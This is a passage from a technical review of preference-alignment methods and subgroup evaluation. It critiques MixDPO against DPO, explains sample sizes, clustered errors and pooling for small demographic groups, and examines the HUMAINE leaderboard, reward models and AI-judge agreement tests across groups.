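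MixDPO also doesn't reliably protect strong minority preferences, which was the original motivation. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer one response (a reward of 1, against 0.5 for the other), and 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). The average reward is −0.1 for the offensive response and 0.5 for the other. But the majority chooses the offensive response 62% of the time and the minority almost never does, so that response wins 56% of all comparisons. DPO and MixDPO both favour it because it wins more than half.

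In the table, DPO pulls hardest on the comparisons the model gets most wrong, whereas MixDPO's pull weakens once a comparison is far enough from what the model predicts. The weaker pull makes sense if the rater made a mistake. But a minority that firmly disagrees with everyone else produces comparisons that look just like mistakes, and MixDPO gives these less influence than DPO would.

PRISM's scores contain some evidence of preference strength, although Imai and colleagues write that alignment datasets don't record it directly. A rater who scores two responses 95 and 20 probably feels more strongly than one who scores them 60 and 55. The scores are noisy, but they are evidence about individual comparisons, while MixDPO applies the same distribution of β to every comparison.

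The researchers also propose the learned variance of β as a measure of how much a dataset's preferences vary. The variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness from roughly 115 raters, and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment. This fits their interpretation, but raters who choose inconsistently could produce the same result. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that anonymous choices between two responses reveal only the average preference for each pair. A 50–50 split could come from two firmly opposed camps or from raters who each choose at random. MixDPO doesn't use raters' identities, so it can distinguish these cases only by assuming that individual choices follow a logistic curve.

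### Gains in margins and win rates

Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO's effect on subgroups with Pythia-2.8B, an older open model trained on PRISM. No demographic group or conversation type had a lower mean margin under either version of MixDPO than under DPO. The macro averages rose while the micro averages stayed about the same, which implies that smaller groups gained more than larger ones.

These gains have most of the same weaknesses as the education margins. They may also partly reflect the scale of the margins, and the researchers don't report preference accuracy, which would help to check this. The low-scoring education groups appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, but the gains are for Pythia-2.8B. The gains are also measured relative to DPO, so they don't show whether the groups with the lowest margins caught up with the others.

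For overall performance, the researchers report win rates, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, in the main text and more fully in an appendix. These are the win rates for DPO and for MixDPO with the settings that the researchers preferred:

| Training data and model | Reported in | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | Main text | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
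| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | Appendix | 58.7% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | Main text | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | Appendix | 69.6% | 65.3% | 58.1% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | Main text | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | Appendix | 75.3% | 76.8% | 61.4% |

The headline result is a gain of 11.2 points on PRISM for the gamma version of MixDPO. In the appendix, the same model and settings gain only 5.3 points, mostly because DPO's win rate is 7.6 points higher there. That difference is larger than the appendix gain itself. Many of the appendix figures are whole numbers or end in a third or two-thirds, as they would with about 300 test prompts instead of 425, so the two tables may come from different evaluations. Both favour MixDPO on PRISM, but they leave the size of the improvement very uncertain.

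The results on Anthropic HH are harder to reconcile with the claim that MixDPO helps subgroups without affecting aggregate performance. The gamma version lost 11 points with Pythia and 17 with Llama, and Imai and colleagues mark both differences as statistically significant. They also say that MixDPO behaves like ordinary fixed-β DPO when preferences are homogeneous, and they chose Anthropic HH as their relatively homogeneous case. By their account, then, the gamma version's win rate should have been close to DPO's. The claim is more defensible for the lognormal version, which did slightly better than DPO in the main text, although the appendix has it 4 points behind for Pythia.

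The appendix also includes controls in which β varied randomly but the model didn't learn its distribution. On PRISM, learning the distribution raised the win rate in two of four cases and lowered it in the other two:

| Model and distribution | Fixed distribution | Learned distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B, lognormal | 63.5% | 61.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, gamma | 49.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, lognormal | 61.7% | 65.7% |
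| Llama-3.2-1B, gamma | 69.3% | 68.3% |

If MixDPO worked by estimating how much preference strength varies, learning the distribution should help more consistently than it does. Some of the improvement may come from using a loss that is less sensitive to badly misranked comparisons.

### Other studies of training and groups

No published study appears to have repeated the education comparison or the tests of MixDPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the name MixDPO for a different method, which applies supervised training to comparisons between responses that are hard to tell apart. Three other studies address parts of the question.

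The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing whether DPO favours a larger group. They picked survey questions on which two American groups, such as college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, most often gave different answers. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. After supervised training and DPO, the models favoured the larger group's answer more often than its share of the data, by an average of 14 to 18 percentage points across the unbalanced mixtures. For a group with a 70% share, an excess of 16 points would mean that the models favoured its answer 86% of the time.

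This happened only on questions that the training covered with different wording. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but usually by less than its share. Supervised training alone produced an excess of 13 to 17 points on the covered questions, so the effect isn't unique to DPO. The measure counts only the model's top answer, which exaggerates small leads. When the researchers compared full distributions of answers, the excess shrank but remained. Liu and colleagues show that a group's share of the data can cause a disproportionate loss, but they represented each group by its most common answer, so the size of the effect may differ for real raters' comparisons.

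In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) scored each group before and after DPO and reported intervals. They trained models to answer as 13 American groups would, then checked how often each model favoured its group's most common answer to about 265 new survey questions. Every group's score rose, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened for politics, gender, education, income and marital status. But for education and income, the 95% interval for the widening included zero, even after averaging over four models. Imai and colleagues' education margins come from small samples and are unlikely to be more precise. Each group in Zhao, Xiao and colleagues' experiment had its own model, so one group's preferences could not outweigh another's in training.

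Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested shared models before and after preference training. They asked the models to answer the World Values Survey as people from 59 countries would, and compared the answers with real ones. Neither DPO nor GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, systematically improved accuracy. In most settings, accuracy remained as uneven across countries as before or became more uneven. This is evidence that preference training doesn't reliably even out differences between groups, but the study measured how well models imitate people on request, not whether those people prefer the models' responses.

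### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test directly whether DPO raises the average while lowering a group's score. Community Alignment's shared prompts would suit a first test because they rule out differences in topic.

1. Choose the groups and scores before training. Three broad levels of education would be better than many small categories.
2. Keep some raters and prompts entirely out of training and use them for the test.
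3. Train several copies of a model with different random seeds, varying one group's share of the comparisons (for instance 2%, 10% and 50%) while keeping the total number the same.
4. Score the same test comparisons in the original model, after supervised training and after DPO. Use complete responses, and report accuracy, the margin and the margin per token.
5. Calculate an interval for each group's change by resampling raters, since one person's comparisons are not independent.
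6. Shuffle the education labels among raters many times and repeat the analysis, to see how large a loss appears in random groups of the same sizes.
7. Have members of each group compare new responses from the models before and after DPO, without knowing which is which.

The test needs far more than eight comparisons per group. Suppose DPO changes whether the model ranks the responses correctly in 20% of a group's comparisons, and accuracy falls by a net 5 percentage points. Detecting that fall with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 625 independent comparisons from the group, and more if each rater supplies several.

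Some raters should also judge the same pairs twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is twice the difference between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. If two raters disagree 50% of the time and a single rater changes their mind 10% of the time, lasting disagreement is 0.8, so most of the split reflects real differences between people. If both figures are 50%, lasting disagreement is 0, and no training method could serve the raters better by telling them apart.

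A test of MixDPO would add it as another arm and compare it with two controls, DPO with β set to 0.12 and MixDPO with a fixed distribution. This comparison would show whether any gain comes from learning how preference strength varies.

The claim that the average hides a loss would hold up if overall accuracy rose while a group's fell, and if the group's loss shrank as its share of the training data grew. If the loss stayed the same whatever the group's share, under-representation would not be the cause. If randomly chosen groups showed losses just as large, the low margins of the small education groups could be noise.

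## Estimating preferences in small groups

The proposed test of DPO needs only about 625 comparisons per group because it scores the same comparisons before and after training, which removes much of the chance variation. Most subgroup evaluations compare different people, so they need more data.

### Sampling error

Suppose 30 people over 55 each compare a model's response with a baseline's. Another 30 people from the same age group would probably produce a different win rate, even if the group's opinion of the model hadn't changed. The standard error measures this variation. For a win rate p from n independent comparisons, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

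| Comparisons | 95% interval for a win rate near 50% |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 2,000 | ±2 points |

An even split among 30 comparisons is compatible with true win rates from 32% to 68%. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many comparisons.

A difference between two groups contains the sampling error of both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs this many comparisons from each group:

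n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a true difference, and each 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 390 comparisons per group. With only 100 per group, an evaluator would detect a true five-point difference about 11% of the time, so a non-significant result would provide almost no evidence about whether the groups differ.

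The formula for the interval also fails in very small groups. If a model wins six of eight comparisons, the formula gives an interval from 45% to 105%. If the model wins all eight, the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that these intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, had the same problem.

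They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For six wins out of eight, this gives an interval of 41% to 93%, and for eight out of eight, 68% to 100%. Both intervals are wide because eight comparisons provide little information.

### Repeated judgements by one rater

All these formulas assume independent comparisons, which several judgements by one rater, like Marta's in the PRISM example, are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a correction for test questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. The same correction works for comparisons grouped by rater:

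SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s(i) − s̄)(s(j) − s̄)

Here s(i) is 1 if the model wins comparison i and 0 if it loses, and s̄ is the overall win rate. The sum covers every ordered pair of different comparisons by the same rater. If raters who favour the model once tend to favour it again, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If a rater's choices are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

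Suppose 50 raters each judge six pairs, and the correlation between two judgements by the same rater is 0.2. The variance is then 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2 times what the simple formula gives, so the 300 comparisons provide only as much information as 150 independent ones. The interval widens from ±5.7 to ±8.0 points. Asking the same 50 people for ten times as many comparisons would narrow it only to ±6.4, whereas asking 300 people for one comparison each would narrow it to ±5.7. For a small group, recruiting more people is usually better than asking the same people for more judgements.

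On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error. But this correction requires a reasonable number of clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered intervals were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every sample size.

When several raters judge the same items, both raters and items repeat. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, a study of readers' preferences between reasoning models and other models, handles this with

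logit P(reader chooses the reasoning model) = β₀ + u(item) + v(reader)

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) treats u and v as random variation around the average preference β₀. A similar model would suit data such as DICES, where the same people judge hundreds of shared conversations.

### False alarms across many groups

If there are no real differences, an evaluator who tests 22 groups at the 5% level would still have a 68% chance (1 − 0.95²²) of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Testing 28 models in each group would take 616 tests and produce about 31 false alarms on average.

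Looking only at the worst group creates the same problem, even without a formal test. If a model's true win rate is 50% in all 22 groups and each group supplies 100 comparisons, the lowest observed win rate will average about 40%.

Two standard corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest:

- Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/22, the next with 0.05/21, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large.
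- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/22, finds the largest k that passes, and accepts all the results up to that point.

The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either correction to every comparison between models, including those a user might have preferred to leave out.

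Stricter tests need more data. At Holm's first threshold, detecting a five-point difference takes about 3,030 comparisons per group instead of 1,570. An evaluator can reduce the number of comparisons needed by choosing a few groups in advance for formal tests and treating the rest as exploratory. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports 18 intervals, labels them as uncorrected, and interprets them only descriptively.

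### The HUMAINE study

HUMAINE is a large attempt to rank models for many groups at once. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US to compare 28 models. They defined 22 strata, or recruitment groups, based on age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country.

Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side, for at least three turns. They picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower measures, such as communication style. Software ran a separate tournament for each stratum and paired models whose relative strength was still uncertain. Participants could belong to more than one stratum, so a young Hispanic Democrat could take part in three tournaments.

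All three authors work at Prolific, which sells participant recruitment and so benefits if developers decide they need carefully selected human raters. However, Petrova and colleagues published the participants' votes, so outsiders can check the analysis. Companies pay Prolific a fee of about 43% on top of participants' pay, according to its *What is your pricing?*. HUMAINE participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 15 minutes. At those rates, 1,570 comparisons from each of two groups would cost a company about £10,000 before tax.

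The dataset contains 119,890 judgements but only about 23,978 comparisons, each judged five times. That averages about 1,090 comparisons per stratum, although the paper gives a range of 1,848 to 2,636. The paper may count the two conversations in each comparison separately.

Even 2,000 comparisons in a stratum would give imprecise win rates. Each comparison involves two models, so each of the 28 models would appear in about 143 comparisons, and its win rate would have an interval of about ±8 points. This is why Petrova and colleagues don't analyse each stratum alone.

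### Wins, ties and group adjustments

Their model extends Bradley–Terry in two ways: it allows ties, and it lets a model's appeal vary with the rater. Each model has a baseline skill and an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. When a rater compares models A and B, A's advantage is

η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (A's adjustments − B's adjustments) / √3

The adjustments are those for the rater's own age, ethnicity and politics, added together. Dividing by √3 keeps the three combined on roughly the same scale as one. The probabilities are then

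P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, and ν is higher for measures on which people often declare ties. Without ties, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward difference of 2η.

Suppose A's skill is 0.10 higher than B's and ν is 0.2. For a younger rater whose adjustments cancel out, A's advantage stays at 0.10. For an older rater, suppose A's adjustments are lower than B's by 0.36 for age, 0.02 for ethnicity and 0.05 for politics. These differences total −0.43, or about −0.25 after dividing by √3, so A's advantage becomes about −0.15.

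| Rater | Advantage of A | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger | +0.10 | 50% | 9% | 41% | 54.5% |
| Older | −0.15 | 39% | 9% | 52% | 43.2% |

In the last column, a tie counts as half a win. HUMAINE's leaderboard adds up these points across one contest with each of the other models, so the maximum score is 27.

Using all the data at once lets the model separate the effects of traits that tend to go together. If older raters dislike A and are also more conservative than younger ones, the model can compare older and younger raters with the same politics. This works only if the data include enough raters with each combination of traits.

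### Partial pooling

An evaluator could use each group's own win rate, which is very noisy in small groups, or give every group the overall win rate, which ignores any differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

estimate = w × group's own win rate + (1 − w) × overall win rate

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true win rates across groups, and SE is the standard error of this group's win rate. The weight w is high if the true win rates differ a lot between groups or this group has plenty of data.

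Suppose the overall win rate is 55%, true win rates vary across groups with a standard deviation of 4 points, and one group's own win rate is 40%:

| Comparisons from the group | Weight on its own data | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 16% | 52.6% |
| 100 | 39% | 49.1% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 41.1% |

If a group scores 40% on 30 comparisons and the average is 55%, the gap is probably mostly due to chance, so the estimate stays close to 55%. With 2,000 comparisons, chance is an unlikely explanation, so the estimate stays close to the group's own 40%.

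HUMAINE pools the adjustments in a similar way and estimates τ from the data. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an article about an earlier release, compares τ to a volume control for these adjustments. If preferences vary consistently with age, τ for age rises and the age adjustments grow. Otherwise, they shrink towards zero. Before it is fitted to any data, the model assumes that groups differ little, with τ at around 0.08 and only a 5% chance that it exceeds 0.25.

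The model has no term for the individual rater. This probably matters little for the paper's data if the participant total counts each person once, because the average is then barely more than one comparison per participant. Models of later data need such a term. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) counts 9,681 raters with at least two comparisons and finds that they tend to judge consistently.

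### Post-stratification

Recruiting similar numbers of people from each group provides enough data on small groups, but the sample then no longer resembles the population. Post-stratification corrects the overall result by weighting each group's estimate by its population share.

In the example with models A and B, suppose half the sample is younger and half is older. A gets 48.9% of the points, so B appears to be better. If 80% of the population is younger, weighting the groups to match changes A's share to 0.8 × 54.5 + 0.2 × 43.2, or 52.3%, which puts A ahead even though no rater's preferences have changed. Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments before calculating the points, which here gives an advantage of 0.05 and the same 52.3%.

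Wu and Bodhwani point out that such a weighted sum works only if each person belongs to exactly one group. HUMAINE's groups overlap, since everyone has an age, an ethnicity and perhaps a party, so Petrova and colleagues weight the groups separately within each of these three traits and add the results. They describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party support, so the political weights must come from another source.

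Reweighting can also make a result less precise. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population but supplied only 30 of 1,000 comparisons. Weighting the group by its share of the population widens the interval for the overall win rate from about ±3 to ±6 points, because 30% of the result now depends on those 30 comparisons.

Weights also can't correct for traits that the study didn't use to calculate them. Older people who take paid studies online are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age. Giving them more weight corrects the sample's age mix but doesn't make them typical of older people.

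### Differences by age, politics and ethnicity

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, illustrates the age difference. Among people aged 18 to 34, it ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries.

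Older participants also declared more ties, with the share rising from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. With 2,000 comparisons in each group, that gap would be nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the software chose pairs separately for each stratum, so older participants may have seen more closely matched models.

Petrova and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard hides meaningful differences. Prolific was more cautious about the earlier release and wrote that the differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

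### What the rank shifts mean

Ranks can exaggerate small differences. If five models have skills of 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and 0, and ν is 0.2, the first model gets 53.6% of the points against the last. If a group's adjustment lowers the first model's skill by 0.09, it drops to fifth place but still gets 49.5% of the points against the model that used to be last. A fall of four places, as large as Magistral's in the US, can therefore correspond to a change of only about 4 percentage points.

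Many models on HUMAINE's leaderboard have similar scores. The interval for Magistral's overall score overlaps closely with those for Grok 4 and Grok 3, and many lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. Prolific now groups the models into statistical tiers and acknowledges that a small shift in preferences can move a model several places when its neighbours are nearly tied. The change in a model's score, with an interval, would be more informative than the change in its rank.

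Some of this movement is sampling error, as with PRISM's regional rankings. The paper doesn't compare its results with those from random groups of the same sizes, so it's unclear how much of the 2.8-place shift is due to chance.

Partial pooling makes the three averages harder to compare because it pulls each group's ranking towards the overall one, and pulls harder when the group has less data. Ethnic minorities probably supplied fewer comparisons than the broad age groups, because most people in the age and politics tournaments were probably white. The smaller shift for ethnicity could therefore mean that ethnic groups differ less, or that there was less data for detecting their differences.

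Outside analysis suggests that some of the ethnic differences are real. Khalaf and colleagues divided HUMAINE's votes by ethnicity and used most of them to choose a mix of models that would protect the worst-served group. The mix raised that group's win rate on the 20% of votes they had held back. Pure noise would be unlikely to carry over to new votes.

Participants chose their own topics, as in PRISM, so differences in topic could also explain some of the age gap. Prolific has since reported that demographics explain only about 1% of the variation in individual judgments, although small individual tendencies can still produce a visible difference between large groups.

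### Combinations of traits

HUMAINE's adjustments are additive, so the effect of being over 55 is the same for people of every ethnicity within a country. Suppose a model gets 55% of the points from everyone except older members of an ethnic minority, from whom it gets 35%. With equal numbers in each combination, an additive model estimates:

| | True score | Additive estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
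| Younger, majority | 55% | 60% |
| Younger, minority | 55% | 50% |
| Older, majority | 55% | 50% |
| Older, minority | 35% | 40% |

The additive estimates understate the problem for the one group that has it and wrongly indicate milder problems for two groups that don't. In real data, older members of a minority would be a much smaller group than the others, so the additive model would fit their score even less closely.

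Combinations of race and gender in DICES showed this pattern. Homan and colleagues also found that the effects of race and ethnicity depended on how severe the harm in a conversation was. But their models that included combinations predicted ratings no better overall than the simpler ones, so overall predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether combinations matter.

Petrova and colleagues tested the additive assumption on tie rates. Combinations of traits accounted for between 7% of the variation (age and politics in the US) and 50% (politics and ethnicity in the UK). These percentages include sampling error. The largest deviation in the US was 2.0 points, while the smallest US combination had 170 comparisons, which gives a tie rate a standard error of about 2.4 points. The largest deviation in the UK was 8.5 points, but Black supporters of Reform UK made only 26 comparisons, which gives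 a standard error above 6 points.

Tie rates measure how often people prefer one model over another, but not which one they prefer. Two groups could declare ties equally often and still prefer opposite models. A test based on tie rates therefore can't show whether the additive adjustments to each model's skill are adequate.

The researchers kept the additive model partly because combinations of all three traits had a median of only 105 comparisons. Combinations of two traits had medians of 400 to 650, which they consider enough for a hierarchical model. But with 28 models, each model would appear in about 36 of 500 comparisons, which on their own would give an interval of about ±16 points.

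### Methods for small combinations

Subgroups shrink quickly as traits are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical test set of 5,000 patients. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Evaluators often leave such small groups out or merge them into "other", which can hide a problem that affects only one group.

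One method predicts each group's score from its traits, with an extra term for every combination of traits. A penalty shrinks the terms that the data don't support. If the evidence for a combination is strong, the estimate for that group can equal its observed score.

SureMap, from Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, makes the structure explicit. For groups defined by sex and age, it assumes

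true score = default + shared effect + sex effect + age effect + effect of this combination

The default is a starting estimate. The method learns the typical size of each kind of effect by minimising an estimate of its own error, so it needs no separate tuning data. If only the shared effect varies, every group gets a similar estimate. If the last effect is always zero, the structure is additive, like HUMAINE's.

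Suppose the first four terms predict a win rate of 52% for older women, but their observed win rate is 36%. If effects of combinations typically have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the 52% is reliable, then with 25 comparisons the group's own result would get a weight of 20%, and the estimate would be 48.8%. With 400 comparisons, the weight would be 80% and the estimate 39.2%. An additive model would still estimate 52%, however many older women took part.

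In tests, both methods were generally more accurate than using each group's own score, especially for small groups. Khodak and colleagues improved the estimates further by adding summary results from other users of the same model, even when there was only one other user. An evaluator might add results from an earlier preference study in the same way, if its groups and prompts were comparable. The tests used tasks such as speech recognition and predictions from medical records, so the size of the gain for preference data is unknown.

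### When pooling hides a real loss

These methods are designed to keep the average error across groups low, but they can still be badly wrong about an unusual group. In the partial pooling example, suppose the 40% win rate is the group's true preference. With 30 comparisons, pooling gives an average estimate of 52.6%, which suggests that the group likes a model it actually dislikes.

HUMAINE is vulnerable to this problem because all 28 models share one τ for each trait and measure. If most models appeal equally to every ethnic group, τ for ethnicity will be small, which will also shrink the adjustment for the one model that serves a minority badly.

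An evaluator can guard against this by publishing the group's own win rate beside the pooled estimate, with an interval for each, and by checking whether the conclusion changes when the analysis allows larger group differences. With a pooled estimate of 52.6%, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the group's true win rate is below 50%, which is a good reason to recruit more of its members. If 400 comparisons still gave a win rate of 40%, the pooled estimate would fall to 44%.

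## Checking reward models and AI judges group by group

Recruiting several hundred members of a small group is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have an AI judge or a reward model score the responses instead. These scores can be misleading if the judge or reward model predicts some groups' choices better than others'.

### How a judge's errors become a group's score

Suppose two groups write their own prompts, and each would prefer a new model's responses 70% of the time. An AI judge matches 90% of one group's choices and 60% of the other's, and its error rate within each group is the same whether or not people prefer the new model's response. The judge's win rate for the new model is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, in the first group and 54% in the second. The evaluator sees a 12-point gap even though both groups prefer the new model's responses equally often.

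An AI judge can also miss a real gap between groups. If both groups use the same prompts and the judge isn't told which group the user belongs to, it gives one verdict per pair of responses. Both groups then get the same win rate, even if one prefers the new model 70% of the time and the other 40%. A reward model has the same limitation. If the reward model was also used in training, a high score is even weaker evidence, because the language model was trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

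To test the judge, the evaluator needs members of each group to choose between the responses in a sample of pairs. If a group's members often disagree with one another, no judge can match their choices very often, so the evaluator should compare how often the judge agrees with members to how often members agree with one another. The evaluator should also compare the win rate calculated from the judge's choices with the one calculated from the members' choices, since a judge can match two groups' choices equally often and still misstate what one of them prefers.

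### Seven reward models and survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models that had done well on a standard accuracy benchmark. One test used OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups. The reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle turned the scores into a distribution:

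P(answer) = e^(r(answer)) / sum of e^r over all the answers

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. For each question, the distance between this distribution and the group's answers is divided by the largest possible distance, and the result is subtracted from 1. Alignment with the group is the average over questions, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

Alignment with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. The choice of reward model affected the score more than the choice of group did. However, these figures depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose a group splits 50%, 30% and 20% over three ordered answers. The distance measure that Elle used for OpinionQA gives these results:

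| Rewards for the three answers | Predicted distribution | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 37%, 33%, 30% | 0.88 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.86 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 99%, 1%, 0% | 0.65 |

The last three reward models rank the answers identically, but their scores differ by up to 0.23. The reward model with no preferences scores better than the one with the largest rewards. A developer can cancel the difference in scale during training by adjusting β, so a gap such as that between 0.732 and 0.930 doesn't show which reward model would produce the more representative language model.

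Elle therefore puts more weight on the order of the groups, which was similar across reward models. On OpinionQA, the mean rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, and the models best fitted people from the American South with less formal education. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and age groups (0.80) but much lower for ethnic groups (0.30). For citizens and non-citizens it was 0.05, which means five models fitted one group better and two fitted the other better.

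A shared order doesn't prove that the reward models learned the same groups' opinions. The model with no preferences would have an alignment of only 0.63 with a group that splits 80%, 15% and 5%, compared with 0.85 for the more divided group. Any reward model with small rewards would therefore seem to favour groups whose members disagree. A count of how often the top-scoring answer matches the group's most common answer would test this explanation, but Elle reports only distances.

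The evidence from PRISM is weaker. Rank correlations for individual attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66, and most PRISM prompts have only one rater, so the groups' scores come from different prompts. Elle also reports the same test statistic, 295.7, for differences between groups in both datasets, which is unlikely to be correct for both. The reward models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Replacing one rater with a judge

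Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, test a judge by putting it on a panel with human raters and checking whether the panel still agrees as well as before. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The test works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of items with replacement, and three human ratings of each item.
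2. Calculate the agreement among the human ratings, R(h).
3. Replace one randomly chosen rating of each item with the judge's rating, and calculate the agreement again, R(m).
4. Allow a loss of 0.1 × (1 − R(h)), a tenth of the human disagreement.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if R(m) plus the allowance exceeds R(h) in at least 95% of the samples.

In simulations with 200 items, the test passed 98% of judges that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. When the simulated raters came from two groups with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that faithfully followed a much smaller group rarely did. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend running the test separately for each group if the judge is supposed to represent all of them. This requires at least three ratings of every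 item from each group, which DICES-350 has and PRISM doesn't.

On DICES-350, four of 11 AI judges passed with the whole pool of raters: two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller, open-weight Gemma-3-12B). The researchers then repeated the test in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed in the Latinx group, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups. Omar and colleagues conclude that averaging across all raters had hidden a misalignment with one group.

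The failures were narrow, however, and the test is harder to pass in some groups than in others. Replacing one rating in three changes the agreement by two-thirds of the difference between the judge's agreement with members and their agreement with one another, provided that the judge uses each label about as often as they do. Ignoring sampling error, a judge therefore needs an agreement with members of more than R(h) − 0.15 × (1 − R(h)):

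| Group | Raters | Agreement among members | Agreement the judge needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Whole pool | 123 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

A judge whose agreement was 0.10 with every group would pass among White raters and fail among Latinx raters. Passing among White raters means little, because a judge that answered at random would almost reach the required agreement of 0.01. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and eight of the 13 groups fall below that.

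Careless raters may have widened these differences. The analysis includes all 123 raters, although the creators of DICES had excluded 19 of them for poor work. Those 19 include five White raters and six Black raters, but none from the 22-member Latinx group. Careless ratings tend to lower a group's agreement, which makes the test easier to pass.

Some of the misalignment could still be real. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra passed among Black raters, where the requirement is nearly as high. The GRASP analysis found that Latine raters in DICES-350 agreed with one another more than with other raters, so a judge that matches the pool's overall ratings could miss a view they share. But the test resamples conversations, not raters, and another 22 Latinx raters might give a different result.

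The number of tests matters here too. A judge passes in a group only if its result is statistically significant, so requiring a pass in every group makes bad judges less likely to pass overall but also makes good ones more likely to fail. A judge with a 98% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only 77% of the time if the tests were independent. To test whether a judge agrees less with Latinx raters than with everyone else, an evaluator could compare its agreement with the two groups on the same conversations, then shuffle the raters' ethnicities to see how large a gap chance produces.

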